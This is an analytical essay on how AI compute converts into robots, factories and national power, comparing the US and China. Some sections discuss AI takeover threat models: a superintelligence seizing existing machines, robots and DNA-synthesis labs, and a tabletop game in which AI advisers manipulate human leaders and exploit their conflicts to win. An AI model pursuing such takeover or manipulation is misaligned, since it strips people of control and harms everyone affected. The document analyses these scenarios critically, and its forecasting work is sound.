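The highest and lowest results in the table differ by a factor of 460,000. If the links were independent, the combined range would be a factor of about 2,000, mostly from work per chip. Replacing the first two links with known revenue narrows the range to a factor of about 25. One good measurement in the middle of the chain therefore removes more uncertainty than small improvements to every link.

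In practice, the links are partly correlated. An AI that can finish longer jobs does more work per chip, and it would probably also give workers better instructions and control robots more reliably. Some forecasters argue that if AI companies are close to automating their own research, they must also be close to having robots that can build power stations and factories. Forecasters who accept this will choose high values for several links at once, and those who doubt it will choose low ones, so two careful forecasters' estimates can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Market prices work against this correlation, because abundant AI work becomes cheaper while scarce robots become more expensive.

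### Disagreements about definitions

Some estimates differ only because they count different things. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the If Anyone Builds It website, estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in the same year is 7 million digital workers. Both figures can be right, because one copy can do the work of many digital workers. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day among 200,000 copies gives each copy about 1,100 tokens a second, far faster than a person can think, and copies can run all day rather than for eight hours.

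The choice of unit matters even more at the physical end of the chain. On paper, the owner's $4.2 billion would also buy 140,000 humanoid robots. If they were fully capable and worked around the clock, they would do the work of almost 600,000 people. Today's robots would do far less, so "140,000 robots" and "105,000 workers" measure different quantities.

Economists often use GDP instead. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI must become to justify technology companies' spending on it. They find that productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In their results, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Because the definition stays the same throughout, this elevenfold range reflects a real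 disagreement about the future. These figures don't show who would own the extra output, or whether it would consist of machines or film scripts.

The time span can matter as much as the unit. If the number of machines doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years, but if it doubles every four years, it grows only 2.4-fold. Two people who agree about what money can buy this year could therefore disagree by a factor of 13 about how many machines there will be after five years.

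Spending at scale would sharply lower the conversion ratio for robots but hardly change the ratio for human labour. If the owners of all 16 million working chips each earned and spent like the owner in the example, they would hire 1.7 million workers, fewer than the world's largest employer has. The same money would pay for 2.2 million humanoids, about 140 times as many as manufacturers made in 2025.

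The ratio also depends on the actor, since a state can requisition a factory that a company would have to buy and an AI would have to control through someone else. A useful estimate would specify all of this in advance, so that any remaining disputes are about facts. For example, it could estimate how many hours of manual labour a company could buy within 12 months with the earnings of a million chips.

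### Taking over the industry that already exists

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could turn compute into power very quickly, because it wouldn't have to build a civilisation first. Creating a skilled person takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI onto every computer it has. They therefore expect that once AI is capable enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will soon exist.

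Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lack of physical infrastructure would not hold the AI back for long, because it could use ours. It could take control of existing machines, have existing robots build better robot factories, or use laboratories that synthesise DNA to develop its own biotechnology. It would depend on human industry only until it had something better. They add that a handful of humans started with nothing and built a technological civilisation, and that a superintelligence would be cleverer and would start from modern industry.

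The point about copying is well supported, since AI companies already run the equivalent of millions of workers. The point about infrastructure is also right, but limited. Every new company starts with other people's roads, suppliers and power stations, so a ratio that assumes an AI must build these from scratch would be far too low. The human example is much weaker evidence. It shows that growth from nothing is possible, but not that it is quick, since people took many thousands of years.

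Estimates depend heavily on whether the AI wants to destroy things or keep them running. Destruction might take very few machines, but an AI without its own industry would still need electricity and spare parts afterwards, and critics argue that power grids would fail within days if nobody maintained them. Defenders of the high ratio reply that a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could scavenge what it needed and slowly rebuild. In online debates, guesses about how long rebuilding would take range from decades to more than 3,000 years. If the longer guesses are right, an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep people working until robots could replace them, giving people years to notice and respond.

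A good test of this position would be to give an AI a budget and access to contract manufacturers, ask it for a new kind of machine, and count how many versions it builds before one works. If its designs routinely worked on the first or second attempt, existing industry would be much easier to exploit than sceptics think, but the AI's speed of thought would matter much less if it needed twenty attempts with weeks of shipping between them.

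### Supply lines and slow experiments

People who expect a low ratio often cite logistics first. To get more chips, an AI needs memory makers, packaging plants and the machines that print circuits, and a shortage of any of these can hold up the rest. Factories also have many specialised problems. Folding sheet metal, for example, is very hard to learn from data, even though it sounds simple.

Some accounts of a fast takeover assume that the AI would not need supply lines because it would have molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would assemble products from local materials atom by atom. Sceptics reply that even a superintelligence would need at least a year of experiments to develop it. Game-playing AIs learned quickly partly because they could play millions of games using little time or material, and the result was always clear. A failed laboratory experiment uses up both,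 and its result may be unclear.

Construction data support the sceptics over short periods. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an essay for general readers, Kording and Marinescu report that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average, so a factory ordered today would produce nothing within the year. Over five years the argument is weaker, because Binder's calculations include construction delays and still allow an automated economy to double every year or two. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that many arguments from physical limits leave out how tight the limit is. They accept that land, energy and capital could hold back growth, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

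Existing supply chains may also be more complicated than necessary. To keep costs low, chip makers use extremely complex machines that print circuits quickly. Electron beams can draw circuits just as finely with much simpler equipment, but far more slowly. An AI that cared more about independence than cost could build huge numbers of these slower machines. Nobody has shown that such a factory would work at scale, but because it might, the difficulty of copying today's supply chain is not a firm limit.

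Falling construction times would be the clearest evidence against a low ratio. If projects planned by AI regularly went from an empty site to full production in six months instead of two years, supply lines would be a much weaker obstacle. Finishing the building sooner would not be enough if the machine tools then took another year to arrive.

### People and organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they think AI's effects, and how fast they arrive, will depend more on how quickly people and institutions adapt than on what the models can do. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap matters for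 physical projects, because a builder can often check a plan only by carrying it out.

Kording and Marinescu collected studies showing that AI's productivity gains can be much smaller across an economy than on individual tasks. In trials of particular tasks or jobs, generative AI raised productivity by 15–56%. In Danish workplaces, people who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. American users reported saving 5.4%, which came to 1.4% across all workers because most didn't use AI. Businesses had also found it hard to build AI into their own processes. While 40% had put general-purpose tools to use, only 5% had succeeded with custom ones.

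Models have improved greatly since these studies, and Anthropic's revenue growth shows that customers can buy AI quickly. But reorganising a company around AI is harder than buying it. Some delays are also outside a company's control. A construction firm that uses AI to plan a bridge in a day may still wait months for a permit.

Slow organisations hold back the whole economy more than they hold back one determined actor. A newcomer with $4 billion can design its company around AI from the start, with no existing departments to persuade, but it would still have to deal with banks, suppliers and inspectors that work at the old speed. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the average ratio across society even if the ratio for a single well-funded company were much higher.

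Comparing new and established firms in the same industry could show how much organisation matters. If new firms using the same AI built warehouses three times as fast as established ones, the established firms' habits would be the main obstacle, and competition would probably remove it. If both kinds of firm were equally slow, the cause would more likely be equipment, permits or the AI itself.

### Evidence on whether thinking and equipment are complements

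Economists express much of this dispute through the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical inputs. A value below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra intelligence can achieve. Kording and Marinescu took their value from American manufacturing, where 0.6 is the middle of the estimated range. They also try values from 0.5 to 0.9 and one above 1.

The choice matters enormously. The table again gives the two inputs equal weight, starts both at 1 and lets only intelligence grow.

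| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1.33 | 19 | no ceiling |

The inputs are complements in every row but the last, yet the ceiling ranges from 2 to 512. The ceiling also depends on the weight of the physical input, which Kording and Marinescu set at 0.2 for illustration. At an elasticity of 0.6, that weight would raise the ceiling from 2.8 to about 11. Their argument that a ceiling exists is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how high it is.

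*Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, notes that the manufacturing estimates of 0.5–0.7 concern traditional machinery rather than AI. It sets the elasticity between physical capital and a combination of AI and workers at exactly 1, because capital's share of income has been fairly stable over the long run. An elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling. Wachter and Wachter call the degree of complementarity "highly uncertain".

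The same argument occurs in AI research, where the physical input is the chips that run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a sceptic's view that even very efficient researchers would eventually slow down without additional chips, because each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research compute and staff can replace each other, using data on how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when compute is measured in raw terms, which means chips and researchers are easy to swap. It falls to –0.10 when compute is measured in experiments as large as the companies' biggest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate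 is not statistically different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one believes that small experiments can stand in for large ones. The data are also thin. There are only 27 yearly observations, from a few companies, and many of the wages and quantities of compute are estimates. Even a precise answer for chips and researchers might be a poor guide to cranes and site managers.

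The elasticity may matter less than how fast the physical input can grow. Kording and Marinescu treat this input as nearly fixed because American capital input grew by only 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and because the price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. At 3.4% a year, physical capital grows by 18% in five years. If it doubled every year, as in Binder's faster estimates, it would grow 32-fold, and the ceiling on output would rise by the same factor. We can't tell from past trends how much AI would speed up this growth, and those trends can change. Denain and Rivière note that production of robotic arms grew quickly again in the 2010s after a long plateau, once Chinese manufacturing expanded.

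Researchers could infer the elasticity from how firms' spending changes. Suppose the price of AI work halves. If the elasticity is 0.6, firms use about 1.5 times as much AI relative to equipment, so their spending on AI relative to equipment falls by about a quarter. If the elasticity is 1.33, they use 2.5 times as much, and relative spending on AI rises by about a quarter.

Recent spending fits the second case, but other changes could explain it. AI has become far cheaper, while capital spending at the five companies that build most AI infrastructure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. AI also became able to do many new tasks in those years, and the companies are building for demand they expect later. A better test would follow one kind of physical work, such as warehousing, over a period when AI got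 cheaper without getting much better at that work.

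## Whether a share of compute can stand for a share of power

An actor's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that it controls. It indicates how much AI work the actor could do but is a poor measure of power. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet China manufactures more and installs almost nine times as many industrial robots.

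Officials and researchers already use compute to compare countries' power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028 and called AI a critical strategic contest with China (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between nations on the assumption that a country's power in AI follows from its total computing speed.

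### When compute share would be enough

Suppose power depends on compute and on an actor's other resources, including factories, workers and weapons. Compute share would still be a good guide to power if actors with more compute had proportionally more of these other resources, if they could use compute to acquire missing resources before rivals responded, or if the other resources made little difference to the outcome. If none of these conditions holds, an actor can own most of the world's chips and still lose.

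Present-day data can show whether other assets rise with compute. Prices and delays determine whether an owner can turn compute into those assets in time. It is hardest to test whether the assets matter at all, because that depends on how capable AI becomes and what its owner wants to do.

### The United States and China

The table compares the two countries on five assets, starting with chips and moving towards physical work.

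| Asset | United States | China | US figure ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world | 10% of world | 7 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Six companies, with about a tenth as much | 10 |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| Manufacturing output | About 17% of world | About 28% of world | 0.6 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | 0.1 |

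The compute and revenue figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The data-centre figures, which cover all data centres and not only those for AI, are International Energy Agency figures cited in 吴's *10张图，看懂中美AI较量*, a Chinese commentary on the Chinese and US AI industries. The manufacturing shares are approximate and based on World Bank data. The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, and BestHub's *2026 AI Index* also puts China ahead in robot installations.

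AI revenue seems to go with compute, but the physical assets don't, and the American lead becomes a large deficit by the last row. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes the same division, with the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical AI. China has also produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to TIME, so a shortage of chips limits its AI development more than a shortage of electricity does.

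Even the quality of AI models follows compute only loosely. TIME reports that Chinese language models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, and 吴 cites estimates that the gap shrank to about four months after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A sevenfold lead in compute has therefore produced a lead of months in quality. One reason is distillation, in which Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones. However, an American company with more chips can run more copies of its model, so the gap in total AI work is probably much wider than the gap in quality.

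### What a national share counts

The best-known figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, in which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large systems and added up their performance by country. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity but think the overall distribution is broadly right. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, warn that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

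Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates of the US and Chinese shares of global AI computing power, 72% and 10%, rest mainly on customs records. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. The two sets of figures use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell by a third. China's share also depends on the unit. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the performance, because its chips are slower on average.

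Smuggling makes China's share of compute even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold worldwide. China's share would be 8% with the lowest smuggling estimate and 15% with the highest. If the United States held 75% at the time, it had between five and nine times as much compute as China.

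A share of existing chips can also differ a lot from a share of new ones. The United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何. The gap in production is far wider. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, 43 to 111 times as many as the 62,000 to 160,000 expected from the Chinese company Huawei. But "American" production mostly means chips designed by American companies, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

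New chips matter so much because total computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, chips from the past twelve months make up 60% of it. A country's share of compute can therefore change within a year or two, while its share of factories usually takes decades.

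None of these figures shows who decides how the chips are used. Pilz and colleagues note that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can reach many systems through the cloud. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models reach more users. No single actor controls the American total. OpenAI, the largest user among AI developers, had about 11% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025. The US government would probably need contracts, new laws or emergency powers to direct the American total.

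### How a large lead shrinks

The CES formula shows what happens to a lead in compute when compute and other assets are complements. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, the exponent ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

**Y = 2CK/(C + K)**

Suppose two countries have the same physical assets, K = 1, but one has five units of compute and the other has one. The leader's output is (2 × 5 × 1)/(5 + 1) = 1.67 and the follower's is 1, so five times the compute gives 67% more output. If the leader doubles its compute to ten units, its output rises only 9%, to 1.82.

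Real countries also differ in physical capacity. The next table uses each country's share of world compute for C and its share of world manufacturing output or robot installations for K. The last column doubles US compute and holds everything else constant.

| Physical asset | Compute figures | US score | China's score | US ÷ China | US ÷ China after US compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
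| Manufacturing | 2025: 75 and 15 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Manufacturing | 2026: 72 and 10 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Robot installations | 2025: 75 and 15 | 11.1 | 23.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Robot installations | 2026: 72 and 10 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The fivefold US lead over China in 2025 shrinks to 1.4 times when manufacturing is the physical asset, and China leads when robots are used instead. Doubling American compute raises the US score by about 11% in the manufacturing case and 4% in the robot case. Even unlimited compute would raise the US score in the manufacturing case by only 24%, because the score cannot exceed twice K.

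By the same arithmetic, doubling China's compute from 10 to 20 units would raise its manufacturing score by 58%, from 14.7 to 23.3. Extra chips are much more useful to the country that is short of them. American export controls on chips can therefore make sense even if America's own compute share greatly overstates its power.

The weights are illustrative, and the results depend on them. With Kording and Marinescu's weight of 0.2 for the physical input and the 2026 compute shares, the American lead in the manufacturing case doubles to 3.8, and China's lead in the robot case becomes an American lead of 1.9. The calculation also treats one per cent of the world's chips as equal to one per cent of its factories, and there is no evidence that they are equal. Robot installations in one year are a particularly narrow measure, since they leave out older robots and human workers. The scores illustrate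 how complementary assets shrink a lead, but they don't establish which country is more powerful.

### Whether compute can buy the missing assets

A country could make up for weak manufacturing if it earned enough from its chips to buy factories. The United States' share of world manufacturing output is 11 percentage points lower than China's, a gap of nearly $1.9 trillion a year. At Forethought's ratio of two dollars of physical capital for each dollar of yearly output, closing the gap would take about $3.7 trillion of buildings and machines.

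If the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the owners kept $4.2 billion a year per million, as in the earlier example, they would have $63 billion a year to invest, and closing the gap would take about 60 years. The $63 billion is already too low because it leaves out chips sold in 2026. If the owners' income grew 2.5-fold a year along with chip sales, they could pay to close the gap within five years. By the fifth year, however, their customers would be spending about $12 trillion a year on AI work, or roughly a tenth of world output. That would be possible only if AI had already transformed much of the economy.

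Investors could pay for the factories sooner. Epoch AI estimates capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and diverting all of it would pay for the factories in about four years. But the money would then come from investors' savings and have little to do with compute. A country with few chips could do the same if it could raise the funds.

Delivery times would add to all of these figures. A large American manufacturing project takes about two years, much longer than American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones. If better AI were the only American advantage, Chinese developers would catch up before the first factory opened. The lead in chips looks more durable. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A compute lead that lasted five years would leave time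 to build a lot, if those who held it started early and the government allowed it.

### A game in which compute was not enough

An actor would need few factories if its AI could get what it wanted through persuasion or software alone. An AI Futures tabletop exercise explored this possibility by having people play governments, AI companies and AIs. One AI faction started with about 20% of all AIs and at one point had slightly more than half. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Money and access therefore went with compute in this game, which should have made compute share a good predictor of power.

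Share of compute predicted some of what happened in the games. In one game, the scenario made China's government competent and very worried about AI. It spent heavily to close the compute gap but still had nothing to offer an American side that refused to negotiate. In an earlier game, the United States proposed a pause, and its lead in compute and international influence made the proposal easy to accept. China couldn't get support for a different proposal, even from economic partners such as Brazil.

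But no one could have predicted how the game would end from compute share. Everyone with influence came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals and won easily. During a power struggle inside an American laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an AI.

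At one point, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan immediately became more important, because its monthly chip production was larger relative to the compute that remained. For example, if factories make new chips equal to 5% of the world's stock each month and missiles destroy 80% of that stock, one month's production equals 25% of what is left. Compute shares measured just before the strikes would have been badly out of date a day later.

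A game like this can reveal moves that a smooth forecast leaves out and show how players respond to each other, but not how likely those moves are. An AI's success in persuading a president, for example, depends on how persuasive the players decide to make it, and one participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and another participant thought China could have bargained more boldly. The humans easily won the game in which the United States led a pause, but the two games differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one asset.

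The missile strikes have a real precedent. Clancy and Naugle report that on 1 March 2026 Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages, and a month later Iran threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Protecting data centres from drones takes air defences, so at least one physical asset matters to anyone who wants to keep their chips. Amazon has enormous computing resources, but it would need a government to provide those defences.

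### Older attempts to measure national power

Political scientists disagreed about how to measure power long before anyone counted AI chips. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, argued that analysts were wrong to treat power like money, because money can be exchanged for almost anything, while a resource that brings power in one situation may be useless in another. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons, for instance, don't help a commander who needs conventional bombs. Baldwin proposed specifying who is trying to get whom to do what before asking which resources would help.

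This criticism applies especially to chips, because they can do so many kinds of cognitive work that they seem as widely usable as money. A country with a large share of compute may be very good at finding flaws in a rival's software and still be unable to stop that rival's army at a border. Saying that it has "72% of the power" would not accurately describe its position in either case.

*Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) introduced the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Equal weighting makes the index simple to calculate across two centuries, but nobody has shown that steel production and military personnel should count equally in every war.

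In 2012, the index gave China about 22% of the world's capability and the United States about 14%. Adding compute as a seventh item, using 2026 shares, puts the United States ahead, with 22% to China's 20%. The two dates are far apart, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that one plausible addition to the index can reverse the ranking. Using compute share alone is a much stronger choice than adding it to the index, because it gives the other six items a weight of zero.

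Beckley (2018) objected in *The Power of Nations* that such indexes count what a country has without subtracting what it needs. A large population produces a lot, but most of that output goes to feeding, policing and protecting people. In the nineteenth century, China had one of the world's largest economies and still lost wars to Britain, which was much smaller but had more to spare per person. Beckley therefore measures net resources, which are what remains after these needs are met, and approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with a billion, the first is ten times as powerful by this measure.

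The multiplication is crude, and it could become misleading if robots did most of the work and had few of the costs that people do. But subtracting costs is just as important for compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models, and it couldn't have moved many of them to a military project without losing customers and income. An actor's power in a crisis depends on how much compute it can spare, which its share doesn't measure.

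Clancy and Naugle try to improve on using a single number to measure a country's power in AI. Besides computing speed, they count how many frontier models a country can use from the latest generation, from the last three and from all generations. They compare this to air forces, where a few modern jets may defeat many old ones. They also measure AI sovereignty, the fraction of that speed and of those models that a country controls itself. A country that uses 10 units of computing speed but owns only 4 would score 0.4 for computing speed. This matters because a country can lose access to borrowed chips during a war. Clancy and Naugle present the measures as notional and haven't yet turned them into a numerical simulation. The measures also describe only power in AI and leave out other sources of power, such as a navy.

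### The case for counting compute

Rejecting compute share requires a better measure of power, and the alternatives have their own problems. Compute is easier to count than most of them. Analysts can combine customs records with chip makers' sales and update their estimates every quarter, whereas a country's willingness to fight may become clear only once a war starts. A range of fivefold to ninefold for the American lead is wide, but it would be unusually precise for a measure of military readiness.

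*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil and steel capacity, which were both scarce and essential to war. The essay points out that chip supply is even more concentrated than oil supply was. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. American export controls have already restricted who can get chips, though imperfectly. Some critics think such restrictions help China by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and governments would be taxing chip imports. Instead, both are spending heavily to get more.

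The comparison with oil is a good one, but it doesn't show that a country's share of compute measures its power. A shortage of oil badly weakened Germany and Japan in the Second World War because tanks and planes couldn't run without it, but a country with plenty of oil and no tanks would also have been weak. Compute may likewise be something a country can't do without. If so, a shortage of compute is strong evidence that a country lacks power, while a surplus is much weaker evidence that it has power.

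Compute also comes at the start of the conversion chain, so a rising compute share might give several years' warning of a shift in physical power. I think this is the strongest reason to track it. But nobody yet knows how reliable the warning is, because too little time has passed to see whether countries that gained compute in 2023 or 2024 go on to gain factories.

Finally, compute might dominate if AI quickly learned to design much better machines. What matters then is the difference in growth rates. If the United States started with 17 units of manufacturing capacity and doubled it every year, while China started with 28 and doubled every two years, the United States would catch up after:

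**time = log₂(28/17) / (1 − 1/2) ≈ 1.4 years**

If the United States doubled its machines every 12 months and China every 13, the United States would need more than nine years to win. In this calculation, a compute lead brings a quick win only if it makes machines reproduce much faster, and a lead of a few months in American models may not do that. More chips could still help if the extra copies of a model found better designs. The calculation also assumes that neither country copies or attacks the other's machines.

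Much of the policy case for compute is compatible with these limits. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 urges American policymakers both to tighten controls on China's access to compute and to speed up the adoption of AI. In its preferred scenario, democracies lead in the quality of models, their use and their worldwide distribution. Use and distribution would not need to be separate goals if compute brought them automatically. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says the US–China contest used to be mainly about who had the most compute and the better model but increasingly tests each country's government and economy.

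### What a fuller model would report

A model of power would have to track several assets separately, because a single score hides which ones an actor lacks. For each asset, it would need to report how much the actor controls, how quickly the actor could turn money or compute into more of it, and how the actor could lose it. The table gives a rough example for the United States.

| Asset | Current position | Time to get much more | How it could be lost |
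|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 72% of compute acquired worldwide since 2022 | Yearly chip sales grow about 2.5-fold | A halt in Taiwanese production, strikes on data centres |
| Factories | About 17% of world manufacturing | About two years for a large project | Shortages of machine tools or electricity, refused permits |
| Robots | About 6% of world installations | More than two years for a very large order of humanoids | Shortages of precision gears, faulty or captured software |
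| Manual workers | Millions, mostly in other jobs | Weeks to hire a few, years to train many | Refusal, strikes, better offers |
| Armed force | A nuclear arsenal and very large forces | More than a decade for a new class of submarine | Enemy attack, soldiers who disobey |

The conversion rates between assets would need ranges that depend on scale, since the first thousand robots cost less apiece than the next million. The model would also have to include rivals' responses. Clancy and Naugle's diagrams cover part of this. In their model, a country that runs short of chips, water or electricity invests in more, but the new supply arrives after a delay, and an adversary can attack whichever input takes longest to replace.

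If Taiwan's chip production suddenly stopped, a country that received no new chips for six months would have 37% less compute than it expected, assuming its compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. American AI companies would lose the most compute because they buy most of the new chips. But cars, machine tools and electronics also need chips, and Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. America and China might therefore keep roughly the same shares of compute while losing very different parts of their physical capacity.
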